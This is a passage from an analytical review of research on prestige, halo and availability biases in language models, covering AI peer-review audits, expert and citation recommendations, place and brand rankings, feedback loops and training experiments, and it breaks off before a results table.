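Some reviews mentioned the affiliation, including one that said "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." Gemini treated the University of Lagos as a sign that the authors might lack resources. In a few cases a model gave the lesser-known institution the benefit of the doubt and scored its work higher. The lower-ranked group also included more universities in Africa, and the authors' names matched the countries, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of prestige from that of nationality.

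A long list of publications had a larger effect. Depending on the model, an author with 100 papers in top venues beat one with none in roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, and rarely lost. This fits a halo effect, but a publication record is also better evidence of skill than an address.

#### Economists, real and invented

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, gave four models 27 versions of each of 330 economics papers. One version was anonymous, six named different universities, and 20 named different authors, half of them leading economists and half invented people. GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 rated papers higher when they carried the name of a top male economist or an elite university than when they were anonymous. The introduction also reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku favored prominent institutions, although the abstract leaves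 that model out.

People can be far more sensitive to fame. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment in which reviewers assessed a finance paper co-written by a Nobel laureate and an unknown junior colleague. Reviewers recommended rejection 22.6% of the time when they saw the laureate's name, 48.2% with no name and 65.4% with the junior author's name. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini's half-point difference is rough, because a Nobel Prize is a much stronger cue than a university, but it doesn't support the idea that models exaggerate human deference to famous names.

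#### A null result

Audits of model reviewers disagree, as *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) notes. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two open models on 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, which were too recent to be in the models' training text. Author identity made almost no difference:

| Model | Anonymous | Prestigious institution | Obscure institution |
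|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

Alharbi also planted 145 errors in the papers and found that the models were no less likely to catch them when a paper carried a prestigious name. This test is useful because a halo effect could lead models to check a paper less carefully, and average scores might not show it.

But these models were poor judges of papers in general. Reading text alone, both gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 to papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected and to papers they had clearly accepted. They also missed almost 88% of the planted errors. Because the models gave nearly every paper about a 7, they had little room to favour Harvard. The obscure institutions were also fictitious, so the models could not have learned a negative association with them.

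The wording of the cue may explain some of the disagreement. *When AI reviews science* (2026) describes a test that added one sentence to a model reviewer's system prompt, saying that the paper came from a "world-leading lab" or a "lesser-known institution". The first description raised scores by 0.25 points on average, and the second lowered them by 0.72. With only a university's name, the model has to rely on what it learned about the university's prestige in training. These descriptions state the prestige outright, in the place where developers put instructions, so a model could reasonably treat them as information it should use.

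### Universities, countries and journals

A famous university is usually in a rich country, and its researchers often publish in famous journals. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) tried to separate the influences of university, country and journal in three experiments. Four models scored candidates from 0 to 10 for scholarships, research jobs, business loans, health grants and public policy projects. Each experiment used 1,440 scores.

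In the first experiment, candidates from MIT scored 0.30 points more than otherwise identical candidates from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. Changing the candidate's name from an English one to a Spanish or Arabic one had no significant effect. The second experiment added a prestigious Mexican university, UNAM, and a little-known American one, Framingham State:

| | United States | Latin America |
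|---|---|---|
| High prestige | MIT: 7.76 | UNAM: 7.53 |
| Low prestige | Framingham State: 7.47 | Guayaquil: 7.45 |

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache report a prestige effect of 0.19 points and a country effect of 0.13. However, MIT is on the favoured side of both comparisons and accounts for most of each effect. The other three universities are within 0.08 points of one another, and the difference between UNAM and Framingham State is not significant. The safest reading is that these models score work higher when it is attributed to MIT, since results from one exceptional university aren't enough to establish how they treat prestige in general.

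In the third experiment, the journal affected scores much more than the university did. A candidate who had published in *Nature* scored 1.94 points more than one who had published in *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, a little-known open-access journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits, while the university made a difference of 0.34 points. All four models showed the journal effect, which ranged from 0.88 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 2.94 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

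Much of this effect may reflect sound judgment. The models were rating people without seeing the papers, and getting a paper into *Nature* is a real achievement. The journals' titles also suggest different subjects, which could affect how well a candidate fits a job or grant. So although this effect is the largest in the three experiments, it is one of the weaker pieces of evidence for a halo.

The scores do match one prediction of the rational account. As in the calculation above, the university's name made less difference when the other evidence about the candidate was stronger. MIT's advantage over Guayaquil was 0.53 points for candidates with a paper in the little-known journal and 0.15 for those with one in *Nature*. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache point out that the scores of MIT candidates with a *Nature* paper may also have been near the top of the range the models use, which would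 produce the same pattern.

The prestige effect is harder to defend for loans. It was 0.28 points, the largest of the five settings in the second experiment, although a university's reputation is weak evidence of whether a business will repay its debts.

### Halo or deference to authority

In the strict sense, a halo effect occurs when a judge's view of one trait influences their view of another. Judges often should defer to experts, and they can do so without this happening.

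Researchers can test a model's deference by adding an endorsement to the work it judges. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to choose between two business plans and added the line "Elon Musk backs this model", or the same line with the name of the investor Peter Thiel or of Saeid Kazemi, one of the paper's authors. Compared with Kazemi's name, Musk's moved the choice by 13.2 percentage points and Thiel's by 12.7.

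Camuffo and colleagues call this a halo effect on an unrelated quality. But their standard question is which business is more likely to succeed, and a company with Musk's money and publicity behind it probably is. A rational judge's answers could easily differ by 13 points for that reason. The comparison also has no version without an endorsement, so we can't tell whether the famous names helped the plan or the unknown one hurt it.

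The evidence is also thin, because the test used only one pair of plans and 20 runs for each name. In the same study, rewording the question without changing its meaning could move the choice by 8 to 28 points. The endorsement test kept the wording fixed, so rewording doesn't explain its result, but another pair of plans could give a very different figure.

Labels on the source of a text can have a similar effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites research in which model judges preferred text labelled as coming from an expert, an unspecified human, a language model and an unknown source, in that order. Trusting experts is sensible when judging whether a claim is true, but harder to justify when judging only the writing.

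The closest tests of a strict halo effect use images. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) tested whether a person's attractiveness in a photograph affected how models judged traits such as trustworthiness. It found a significant effect in the expected direction in 28 of 33 scenarios for Qwen2, 32 for LLaVA 1.5 and all 33 for Pixtral. Attractiveness is not evidence of honesty, so this effect can't be defended as a reasonable inference in the way that favouring a *Nature* paper can.

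*Does the Outfit Change the Price?* (2026) tests for the halo effect with an object, a $2.43 necklace that six models priced in different settings. Four priced it at least about 1.9 times higher when a person in formal dress wore it than when it was laid flat on its own. A written description of the setting moved the price in the same direction for all six, so at least part of the effect comes from associations between words and status. The necklace was visible in the photographs, so the models did not have to rely only on a guess a shopper might reasonably make, that someone in formal dress owns better jewellery.

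### Models released in 2026

Most of the peer-review audits used models from 2024 and early 2025. Wang and Song (2026) ran the best test of newer models in *When the Text Is Silent*. They attached the names of 995 public figures to short notes about ordinary applicants and asked the models for a leadership score from 1 to 10. Because the models were told to base the score only on the note, any effect of the name is an error.

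When the notes mentioned only hobbies, a famous name raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's average score by 0.28 points, from 1.08. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose by 0.22 points, but the increase was not significant after correction in the 70% of names that Wang and Song had held back to confirm their findings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no effect, but it gave almost every applicant a 5, so it may have defaulted to that score because it had so little information.

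In one condition, the applicant had an ordinary name, but the note added the almost irrelevant detail that they had "once met" a celebrity briefly at an airport. When the rest of the note was sparse, this sentence raised GPT-5.6 Luna's leadership score for the applicant by 0.19 points, and the effect held up in the confirmation set. When the note was detailed, the same sentence lowered the score by 0.25 points. A simple halo effect should not change direction depending on how detailed the note is. The comparison note had no airport sentence, so some of the change could come from adding any trivial remark. A note that mentioned meeting an unknown person at an airport would have been a better control.

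Wang and Song also checked whether models would use remembered facts about a celebrity to fill gaps in a text. Given only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden, GPT-5.6 Luna classified her as an entertainer. Across all the names, it chose the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often when the text used the celebrity's name than when it used an invented one, although it was told to use only the text. When the text stated a different occupation, none of the three models chose the remembered one.

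A small average effect can hide larger ones that cancel out. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to grade the writing in four documents, changing only the source given in the filename. Average effects were mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10. For Gemini, the label "Chen" lowered scores by an average of 0.05 points compared with "Sergey", but it raised the score for an economics answer by 0.24 points and lowered the score for a book extract by 0.35.

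Popov's labels vary the source more than its prestige, so they don't measure a halo effect. The results still make averages such as Alharbi's less reassuring, because a label can help one document and hurt another, and authors care about the score on their own paper. With only four documents, it is unclear why the effect differs.

### Fame, praise and the training text

If these effects come from training data, their size should depend on what people have written about each name. None of the audits above compares the change in scores with how often, or how favourably, the training text mentions the university, journal or endorser.

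Wang and Song come closest to testing whether more coverage earns a higher rating. GPT-5.6 Luna's tendency to fill in a celebrity's occupation was 30.7 points for people who had received steady public attention over the year, 18.0 for those with intermittent attention and 7.3 for those with a single month of fame. The total number of Wikipedia page views made no reliable difference. Steady attention may produce more text than a brief scandal, but page views measure what people read, and the model learned from what people wrote. The sample also includes only very famous people, which makes an effect of volume harder to detect. The most important limitation is that the study tested recall of facts, not ratings.

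*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar limit. It reports that models identify the author of a text more accurately when the author's name has more Google search results, but a model could recognise a writer and still rate the work poorly. As the earlier example of the two laboratories showed, heavier coverage gives no advantage unless it is also slanted.

Howell and colleagues looked for such a slant by having another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, generate 8,000 CVs for their authors. In these CVs, the odds of having tenure were about 26 times higher at Harvard and Stanford than at the less prestigious universities. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions, so the model had not learned the true rates. It may have learned from text about Harvard academics, which mostly covers eminent ones, or it may have given prestigious people every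 mark of success, which would be a halo effect in the strict sense. The CVs came from a different model than the reviews, so they suggest a cause for the lower scores but can't establish it.

### Hiding the name or asking the model to ignore it

The simplest remedy is to remove the name. When Wang and Song replaced each name with a placeholder, GPT-5.6 Luna stopped filling in occupations, ages and countries from memory. Masking also makes the famous and ordinary versions of an application identical, so the name can't affect the leadership score. Where the text gave a pronoun, masking improved accuracy on gender because the name could no longer skew the model's answer.

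Removing the name doesn't always conceal the author. GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten PNAS papers from the text, and stopped only after Howell and colleagues altered titles and abstracts. Those papers were probably in its training data through earlier drafts and press coverage. Masking may therefore fail most often for well-known work, where a halo effect is most likely.

In a small literary example from *What is Good?* (2026), a model often named the author of a passage in its reasoning before rating it. The extracts from García Márquez and Woolf scored 10, and the one from Ishiguro scored 9. New passages imitating these three writers, which the model could not recognise, each scored two points lower. The model did not recognise the extract from James Baldwin, which scored 8, the same as its imitation. Recognition could explain this pattern, but the imitations may also have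 been worse writing, and four authors are too few to tell.

Masking also removes any useful information in the name. In the calculation with 4 to 1 evidence, a judge who can't see the laboratory's name gives both papers 80%, instead of 86% and 73%. Those scores are slightly less accurate if the starting figures are right. Many people would accept the lost accuracy so that a good paper from an obscure laboratory gets the same score as one from a famous laboratory.

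Instructions are less dependable. Telling models to ignore the necklace's setting reduced the effect by about a quarter in one model, but another's estimate moved in the wrong direction. Wang and Song had more success with a reminder that the person in the text might share a celebrity's name but was not that celebrity. It eliminated GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported labels as completely as masking did. The reminder may have worked better because it included a fact that made the name irrelevant, whereas an instruction to ignore a cue doesn't explain how to do so.

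The reminder also made GPT-5.6 Luna too cautious about the text itself, and its accuracy on gender fell from 85.9% to 77.7% even where a pronoun gave the answer. A general demand for accuracy made the original problem worse. When the prompt warned that experts would check the labels and that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project, the gap in supplied occupations grew from 17.0 to 25.7 points. Most of the memorized facts were true of the celebrity, so supplying them could satisfy the demand for accuracy.

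## Whom and what models bring up when asked an open question

In tests of the halo effect, researchers supply the names and the model judges the work. But users often ask the model to suggest experts to consult, papers to read or a drill to buy. Obscure candidates may then go unjudged because the model never names them. Researchers study this by asking a model the same open question many times and comparing its answers with a baseline, such as all the physicists it could have named. Whether the answers look biased often depends on the baseline.

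### Physicists

Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked six open models from Meta, Google and Mistral to recommend physicists. In one prompt, they asked for the "top 5 most influential experts in the field" who had published in the journals of the American Physical Society. In others, they asked for people in a particular subfield, decade or career stage, or for scientists similar to a named one. They sent each request three times a day for a month and compared the answers with the society's publication records.

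Scientists based in the United States make up 30% of the authors in those records but more than half of the recommendations in every task. All six models favoured senior, productive and highly cited researchers. Barolo's thesis on this kind of audit reports that Nobel laureates made up 22% to 35% of recommendations, compared with a baseline of 0.032%.

That comparison uses the wrong baseline for some of the questions. Someone who asks for the most influential physicists doesn't want a random sample of everyone who ever published a physics paper, and Nobel laureates are a good answer.

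The requests for early-career researchers are better evidence of a bias because they rule out most famous people. When asked for physicists at a particular career stage, the most accurate model chose people at the right stage only a little over half the time, and most models did worse on early-career researchers than on senior ones. The models may have invented some of the wrong names. But any real physicist wrongly listed as early-career had a longer career than the user asked for, and had probably appeared in more text.

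Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in a sequel also called *Whose Name Comes Up?*, audited 22 models and scored their lists against two baselines. Diversity is highest when a list divides evenly among groups. Parity is highest when the list matches the groups' shares in the database:

parity = 1 − ½ Σ |share of the list − share of the database|

They sorted physicists into four levels of prominence, which contain the bottom 50%, the next 30%, the next 15% and the top 5%. Three invented lists of 100 names show how the two scores behave:

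| List | Diversity | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 from the top 5% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 25 from each level | 1 | 0.70 |
| 50, 30, 15 and 5 from the four levels | 0.82 | 1 |

The first list scores worst on both measures, but it is the only one that could correctly answer a request for the 100 most influential physicists. Either of the other lists would be more useful to a conference organiser who wants to hear from new people.

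Some prompts unintentionally favor famous people. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked models for 50 machine learning scholars, each with "one of their most famous essays", so a list of well-known scholars partly reflects the request.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez found that making a model's output more random changed the names from one run to the next but barely changed the mix of people. Asking only for women brought the mix of prominence closer to that of the database, although more of the names failed to match a real physicist. So the models seem able to name some less famous physicists whom they leave out by default.

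The user's location also affects whom models name. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) varied the language, location and role in prompts to 43 models. According to a summary of the results, prompts that mentioned Japan produced accurate lists that leaned towards highly productive scholars, while prompts that mentioned South Africa produced less accurate lists.

### References

In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), Algaba, Holst and colleagues gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 papers. They asked it to suggest as many relevant references as each paper had, without searching the web. About 43% of the roughly 275,000 suggestions matched a real publication. Of these matches, about 90% were among the top 10% most cited works in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top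 1%.

GPT-4o cited the most-cited 1% of papers more than 60 times as often as it would have if every paper had an equal chance of a mention. Human authors also favour these works heavily, but GPT-4o named them a little more than twice as often as they appear in the papers' real reference lists. Because citation counts are totals of real references, a model that matched those lists would cite works roughly in proportion to their existing citations. It would look accurate compared with the real lists but very skewed compared with equal mention.

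Neither standard measures quality. Algaba and colleagues found that the suggested references were about as close in topic to each paper as its real references, but a famous paper can be on topic without being the best source.

GPT-4o may remember exact titles only for famous works and garble the rest. If so, discarding suggestions that don't exist would leave mostly famous ones. To test this, Algaba and colleagues kept only the most cited entries from each real reference list, matching the number GPT-4o had got right. GPT-4o's references still had more citations, so discarding alone can't explain the gap in citations.

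*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) suggests that ten newer models also favor highly cited papers. The median number of citations for their real references ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5 nano. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 invented the most references but had the lowest medians, the opposite of what we would expect if discarding invented references caused the skew. The study exaggerates the bias by comparing these figures with field medians of 50 to 100 citations, because careful authors also favor papers with more citations than the median.

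Human reference lists are also a flawed standard because researchers cite themselves and their collaborators. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to fill the gaps. In the original papers, 7% to 10% of citations were to the authors themselves or their direct collaborators. The models' figure was at most 1.6%, a difference many people would welcome.

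### Countries and cities

The right baseline depends even more on the question when models suggest places. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) asked models to suggest countries in response to five requests, one of them from a user who wanted a community that valued "integrity, kindness, and respect". The countries that models mentioned had a median of 3.15 infant deaths per 1,000 births, compared with 14 for those they left out. A parent choosing where to live has good reason to prefer the first group. But low infant mortality is weak evidence of kindness, so the same preference in response to the request about community values would look like a halo effect of national wealth.

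The largest audit of places is *The silicon gaze* (2026), for which Kerche, Zook and Graham sent 20.3 million queries to ChatGPT, using the small model GPT-4o mini. They made the model choose between two places on questions such as which country's technology sector is growing fastest and where people are more beautiful (*When Models Map the World*, 2026). The model repeatedly favored richer, well-documented regions, according to the University of Oxford (2026). Euronews (2026) reports that ChatGPT tended to rank countries higher when it had more information about them.

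Kerche and colleagues list availability among five biases that explain the rankings. This is plausible, but text about rich countries is both more plentiful and more favourable, so the correlation doesn't separate the effect of how much text there is from the effect of how favourable it is. A forced choice between two places also hides how small a preference is, as win rates did in the peer-review audits.

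Some of the rankings may also be right. Axios' *What ChatGPT thinks about San Francisco* (2026) reports that the city ranked in the top five of 91 American cities for innovation. San Francisco gets a lot of coverage for its technology companies, but it also has many of them. Researchers could check that answer against patents or investment, but they have no comparable measure for the answers about beauty.

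*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models with prompts that give no reason to prefer any region, some of which state that the options are equivalent. A single answer doesn't show bias, since the model has to pick something, but repeatedly picking the same regions does. On the paper's scale, where higher scores mean stronger preferences, ten models ranged from 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 9.5 for GPT-3.5.

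### Brands and programming languages

The evidence on brands is more mixed. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) tested six models with prompts that named only a type of product. The models often left out large, established brands, and the study found very limited evidence of a bias towards popular ones. For cordless drills and hiking jackets, they tended to recommend premium brands instead of mass-market ones. Some of the missing brands appeared once the prompt described what the buyer needed. More pointed questions showed that a model could contain detailed information about a brand and still rarely recommend it.

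Relative to sales, these models can be biased against popular brands. They may still be following text frequency, because people who write about hiking jackets online may mostly write about expensive ones, so that the best-selling brand isn't the most mentioned. Counting the mentions would test this. If the premium brands are better, the recommendations could be good advice for buyers who can afford them.

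For programming languages, researchers can compare popularity with technical merit. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) asked models to write the first code for projects where speed matters. The paper treats languages such as C, C++ and Rust as the best choices for these projects, but models chose Python, which is much slower, most often in 23 of 40 combinations of model and project.

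Those 23 choices are mistakes if judged by speed. But help and ready-made code are easier to find for a popular language, and a user who wants a quick first version may be happy with Python. The models tested include Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.2 3B, so the figure may not describe current coding assistants.

Python became the most popular language only recently, and first had the most contributors on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024. The study therefore suggests that models prefer Python because model developers gave it extra weight when they assembled the training corpus, or encouraged it in later training. If so, the preference reflects their decisions at least as much as the share of the world's code that is written in Python.

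### Fame or praise

A model that keeps naming Nobel laureates may do so because their names appear often in text (availability) or because people write admiringly about them (a halo effect). Most of these audits can't distinguish the two, since the names at the top of the lists are both frequent and praised. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) acknowledges this problem for brands. When products were otherwise identical, models recommended the better-known brand almost every time, but when the products differed in quality, their features explained 82% of the variation in recommendations. The brand effect included everything the models had learned about the brand, and the paper leaves it to future work to separate name frequency from that knowledge.

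To separate them, researchers would need names that are frequent but criticised, such as the author of a notorious retracted paper, and names that are praised but rare, such as the winner of a specialist prize. The two explanations make different predictions about who should come up when a user asks for experts:

| | Mostly praised | Mostly criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned often | Both explanations | Availability only |
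| Mentioned rarely | Halo effect only | Neither |

Researchers could also ask models for the most overrated physicists. Asking about a party's disadvantages as well as its advantages similarly helps to separate a halo effect from the effect of the volume of text.

Liu and colleagues' citation experiment comes closest to this comparison. They used a model to label each citation as supporting a claim, contrasting with it or merely mentioning a work. For supporting citations, the tested models chose papers with up to about 4.5 times as many citations as the papers people chose. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, where two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose less-cited papers than people did. If models simply produced whatever name came up most often, fame should have helped about as much for contrasting citations as for supporting ones.

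This looks more like a halo effect, but Liu and colleagues offer another explanation: highly cited papers may appear more often in positive contexts in the training data. A model could then be reproducing the names that usually follow approving sentences, without judging the papers. Counting how often each paper is praised and criticised in the training text would help test this.

The models also criticised less overall. Contrasting citations made up 19% of the human total and 11% to 17% of the models'. Of the sentences in which people had contrasted their work with another paper, the models turned 12% to 31% into endorsements. The contrasting citations that remained may therefore be unusual.

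### When the model can search

Many assistants now search the web before they answer, so a skewed list can come from the search results, from the model's choice among them, or from both. Espín-Noboa and Méndez compared two Gemini 2.5 models with and without search. With search, the recommended physicists became slightly more alike in career profile and less diverse in gender and ethnicity. The researchers suggest that senior scholars and those in rich countries are more visible online. Search therefore seems to add some skew on this task. But the researchers didn't compare the final lists with the pages the search returned, so the models may also have favoured certain people within the results.

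Search also leaves some of a model's habits unchanged. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search, its citations were about as uncritical as before.

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, isolated the model's influence on citations by giving models randomly chosen papers instead of search results. They collected 120 real papers on one machine learning topic and showed models 30 at a time. The papers kept their titles and abstracts but had invented authors and randomly reassigned years, with no journals or citation counts. Eleven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote short articles that could cite at most 10 of the 30.

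The most cited tenth of the papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Even models from different companies largely favoured the same papers. Eight human experts who made 53 of the same selections showed no detectable shared preference. Their top tenth received 18.9% of citations, compared with 18.7% under random choice on that smaller set. However, one person made 41 of the 53 selections, so this is weak evidence about experts in general.

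Neither search results nor visible prestige can explain the concentration, because the models could see every candidate but no famous names. GPT-5 mini's preferences barely changed when other models reworded the titles and abstracts, which suggests that it wasn't relying on exact wording to recognise popular papers. It could still have recognised them by their ideas, so Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models learned a consensus about which papers to cite or share a standard for how a citable paper reads.

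Part of the preference was for papers on core methods over applications, so some of the concentration in citation audits may come from the papers' content and have little to do with their fame. The experiment provides weaker evidence about very famous papers, because it included only papers with 50 to 500 citations.

### Whether the skew feeds on itself

People publish text that models helped to write, and later models train on it. If current models mention famous people too often, future training data could be more skewed than it is now.

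Adding model-written text to a corpus increases the corpus's skew only if the model exaggerates that skew. Suppose famous scientists receive 60% of the mentions in a corpus, and each new version of the corpus is four fifths text from the previous version and one fifth model-written text. If the model also gives them 60% of its mentions, their share stays at 60%. If it names only famous scientists, their share rises to 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%, and then to about 74% in the next version.

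GPT-4o exaggerated the skew in citations, which gives some support to the first step of this loop. For the loop to continue, authors must also keep the suggestions, and later models must learn from the resulting papers. None of these audits tracks suggestions through those later steps.

Alemohammad and colleagues came closest to measuring this. In a 12-round experiment with eight of their models, they added the 120 articles from each round to the pool of papers for the next. By the end, the original papers made up a twelfth of the pool but received 15.6% of the citations. Models cited an original paper 63% of the times they saw it, up from 33% in the first round.

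Much of that increase could come from a fixed preference, although it looks like a preference that strengthens itself. If a model prefers the original papers, each one is more likely to be cited when fewer other originals appear beside it. Alemohammad and colleagues confirmed this by comparing selections within the same round, where the pool was identical. For the most strongly affected model, each additional original in a selection lowered the other originals' chances by about 3 percentage points. They don't attribute the whole increase to this effect, because later generations of model-written papers also received fewer citations.

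Overall concentration didn't clearly grow either. In the first round, the top tenth of papers received 9 to 15 percentage points more of these eight models' citations than they would have by random choice. In the last round, the excess was 2 to 11 points. The two figures are hard to compare because the pool was 12 times larger by then, but they show no sign of a runaway effect.

The experiment left out an important part of the real feedback loop. Search engines and human readers pay more attention to papers that others have cited, but in the experiment a citation never made a paper more likely to appear in later selections. Alemohammad and colleagues mention early evidence that AI tools raise individual scientists' output while narrowing the range of topics that science as a whole studies. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but it could also happen if scientists who use AI moved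 to the topics where it is most useful.

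## Experiments that change what a model is trained on

To test whether a bias comes from training, researchers have to change the training and see whether the bias changes too. Training a large model from scratch is very expensive, so most of these experiments use small models or change only the last stage of training.

### A classifier that expects no interaction

Lin and Ng (2023), in *Mind the Biases*, reported availability bias in a model they had tuned to label pairs of drugs mentioned in sentences. Four of the five labels were for different kinds of statement about an interaction, such as its effect or advice about it. The fifth, "no interaction", was the label for 85.2% of the pairs in the training data.

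To find out what the model answered by default, Lin and Ng took 20 sentences from each of the five classes and replaced the medical terms with "N/A". They reasoned that an unbiased model with nothing to go on would pick each label 20% of the time, and they counted any departure from that as availability bias:

availability score = | share of content-free prompts given the label − 20% |

The highest possible score is 80, for a model that gives every prompt the same label. Lin and Ng tuned the model on different amounts of data and got these results for "no interaction":

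| Training examples | Content-free prompts labelled "no interaction" | Availability score | F1 score on real interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.3% | 26.3 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 77.7 | 12.4% |
| 1,000 | 59.7% | 39.7 | 56.2% |
| 10,000 | 67.0% | 47.0 | 74.6% |
| 25,296 (all) | 72.0% | 52.0 | 80.4% |

The F1 score combines how many of the real interactions the model finds with how often it is right when it reports one.

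In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad describes the bias as increasing with the amount of training data, but the bias scores peak at 100 examples, fall by about half at 1,000 and then climb again. Judging by the F1 scores, the bias may have fallen because the model could use the wording of a sentence to some extent after 1,000 examples. After 100, it was still very poor at recognising interactions and gave nearly every content-free prompt the most common label.

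Thorstad also mistakes the model that Lin and Ng trained for GPT-3. It was BERT-base, which is much smaller, and they used GPT-3 only to write paraphrases for a separate test of framing effects. The experiment is therefore about a small model and the data for one narrow task, and has little bearing on how imbalanced web text affects a large assistant.

#### Is a learned base rate a bias?

Thorstad's main objection is that the model learned something true. Most pairs in the data don't interact, so a reader who can't tell what a sentence is about should guess "no interaction". He adds that the 20% standard depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If Lin and Ng had merged the four interaction labels into one, the standard would have been 50%, and the fully trained model's score would have dropped from 52 to 22 with no change in its behaviour.

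He seems right to reject the 20% standard. Lin and Ng counted only the model's top answer for each prompt, so a rational guesser who knew only the base rate would always answer "no interaction" and get the worst possible score.

The prompts also still contained some information. One kept the words "competes with" between the blanks, which is a good clue that the drugs interact. Eighty of the 100 prompts came from sentences about interactions, so a model that picked up such clues would give fewer "no interaction" answers and get a lower score. The score therefore depends on both the model's default answer and its skill at using the remaining words.

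But whether the learned base rate is rational depends on where people use the model. Lin and Ng's test data had the same skew as their training data, so within the experiment the base rate was correct. Suppose instead that a pharmacist uses the model only on sentences about pairs that a colleague has already flagged as suspicious, half of which do interact. The wording of one sentence is four times as likely if the drugs interact:

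| | Share of pairs that interact | Odds after reading the sentence | Probability of an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 14.8% | 14.8/85.2 × 4 = 0.69 to 1 | 41% |
| Flagged pairs | 50% | 50/50 × 4 = 4 to 1 | 80% |

The model would answer "no interaction" when an interaction is four times as likely as not. Its reasoning would be the same as in Lin and Ng's test, but its training data would no longer represent the cases it is asked about. Thorstad's defence concerns only how a model uses its data, so it doesn't cover this mismatch.

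### Belief bias before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is easier to study than pretraining, because developers often release versions of a model from before and after tuning. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared such pairs on syllogisms and on two biases in choices between products or gambles.

They measured belief bias differently from Bertolazzi and colleagues, using arguments made of nonsense words as a neutral baseline. One score is the model's accuracy on valid arguments with believable conclusions minus its accuracy on valid nonsense arguments. The other is its accuracy on invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions minus its accuracy on invalid nonsense arguments. Both scores therefore measure how much belief helps when it agrees with logic.

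| Model before and after tuning | Valid arguments, before | Valid arguments, after | Invalid arguments, before | Invalid arguments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and text-davinci-003 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| T5 and Flan-T5 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B and Mistral 7B-Instruct | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The two OpenAI models may differ in more than their tuning, but the other comparisons better isolate its effect. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning introduces or amplifies these biases.

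The "before" scores are weak evidence that pretraining leaves a model unbiased, because random guesses or a fixed answer would also give zero, as with Bertolazzi and colleagues' score. Among the OpenAI models from GPT-3 to text-davinci-003, bias scores rose along with accuracy, as we would expect if a model has to attempt the task before believability can affect its answers. GPT-4 reached 84% accuracy, but with lower belief scores than text-davinci-003.

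The pretrained models' belief scores stayed low even when Itzhak and colleagues put examples in the prompt to show the question format, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't seem to explain the low scores. The models may still have lacked the logical skill. Lampinen and colleagues had already found belief bias in Chinchilla, which had no instruction tuning, so tuning isn't always necessary for the bias.

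The comparison also doesn't identify what in the tuning data is responsible. Flan-T5's developers tuned it on standard language-processing tasks, OpenAI is thought to have used assistant-style requests and answers, and the data for Mistral 7B-Instruct is unknown. All three models became more biased, so the cause may be something these datasets share, or tuning may have made the models better at attempting the task.

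### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025) swapped the instruction data between two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, to separate its influence from that of pretraining. They call this method cross-tuning. Both models have public training data. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5's had used Flan, which combines over 1,000 language-processing tasks. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each model on each dataset three times, using different random seeds to vary details such as the order of the examples, which produced 12 tuned models.

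They scored every model on 32 biases, 30 of which came from Malberg and colleagues' tests, and then checked which models had similar sets of scores. If instruction data creates the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar scores. If pretraining creates them, models with the same pretrained base should.

They measured this with the silhouette score, which for each model is:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

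Here a is the model's average distance from the other members of its own group, and b is its average distance from the other group. The average over all the models is near 0 if the grouping is meaningless and approaches 1 if the groups are tight and far apart. Itzhak and colleagues calculated it once from the 32 bias scores and once from about 6,000 scores for individual scenarios:

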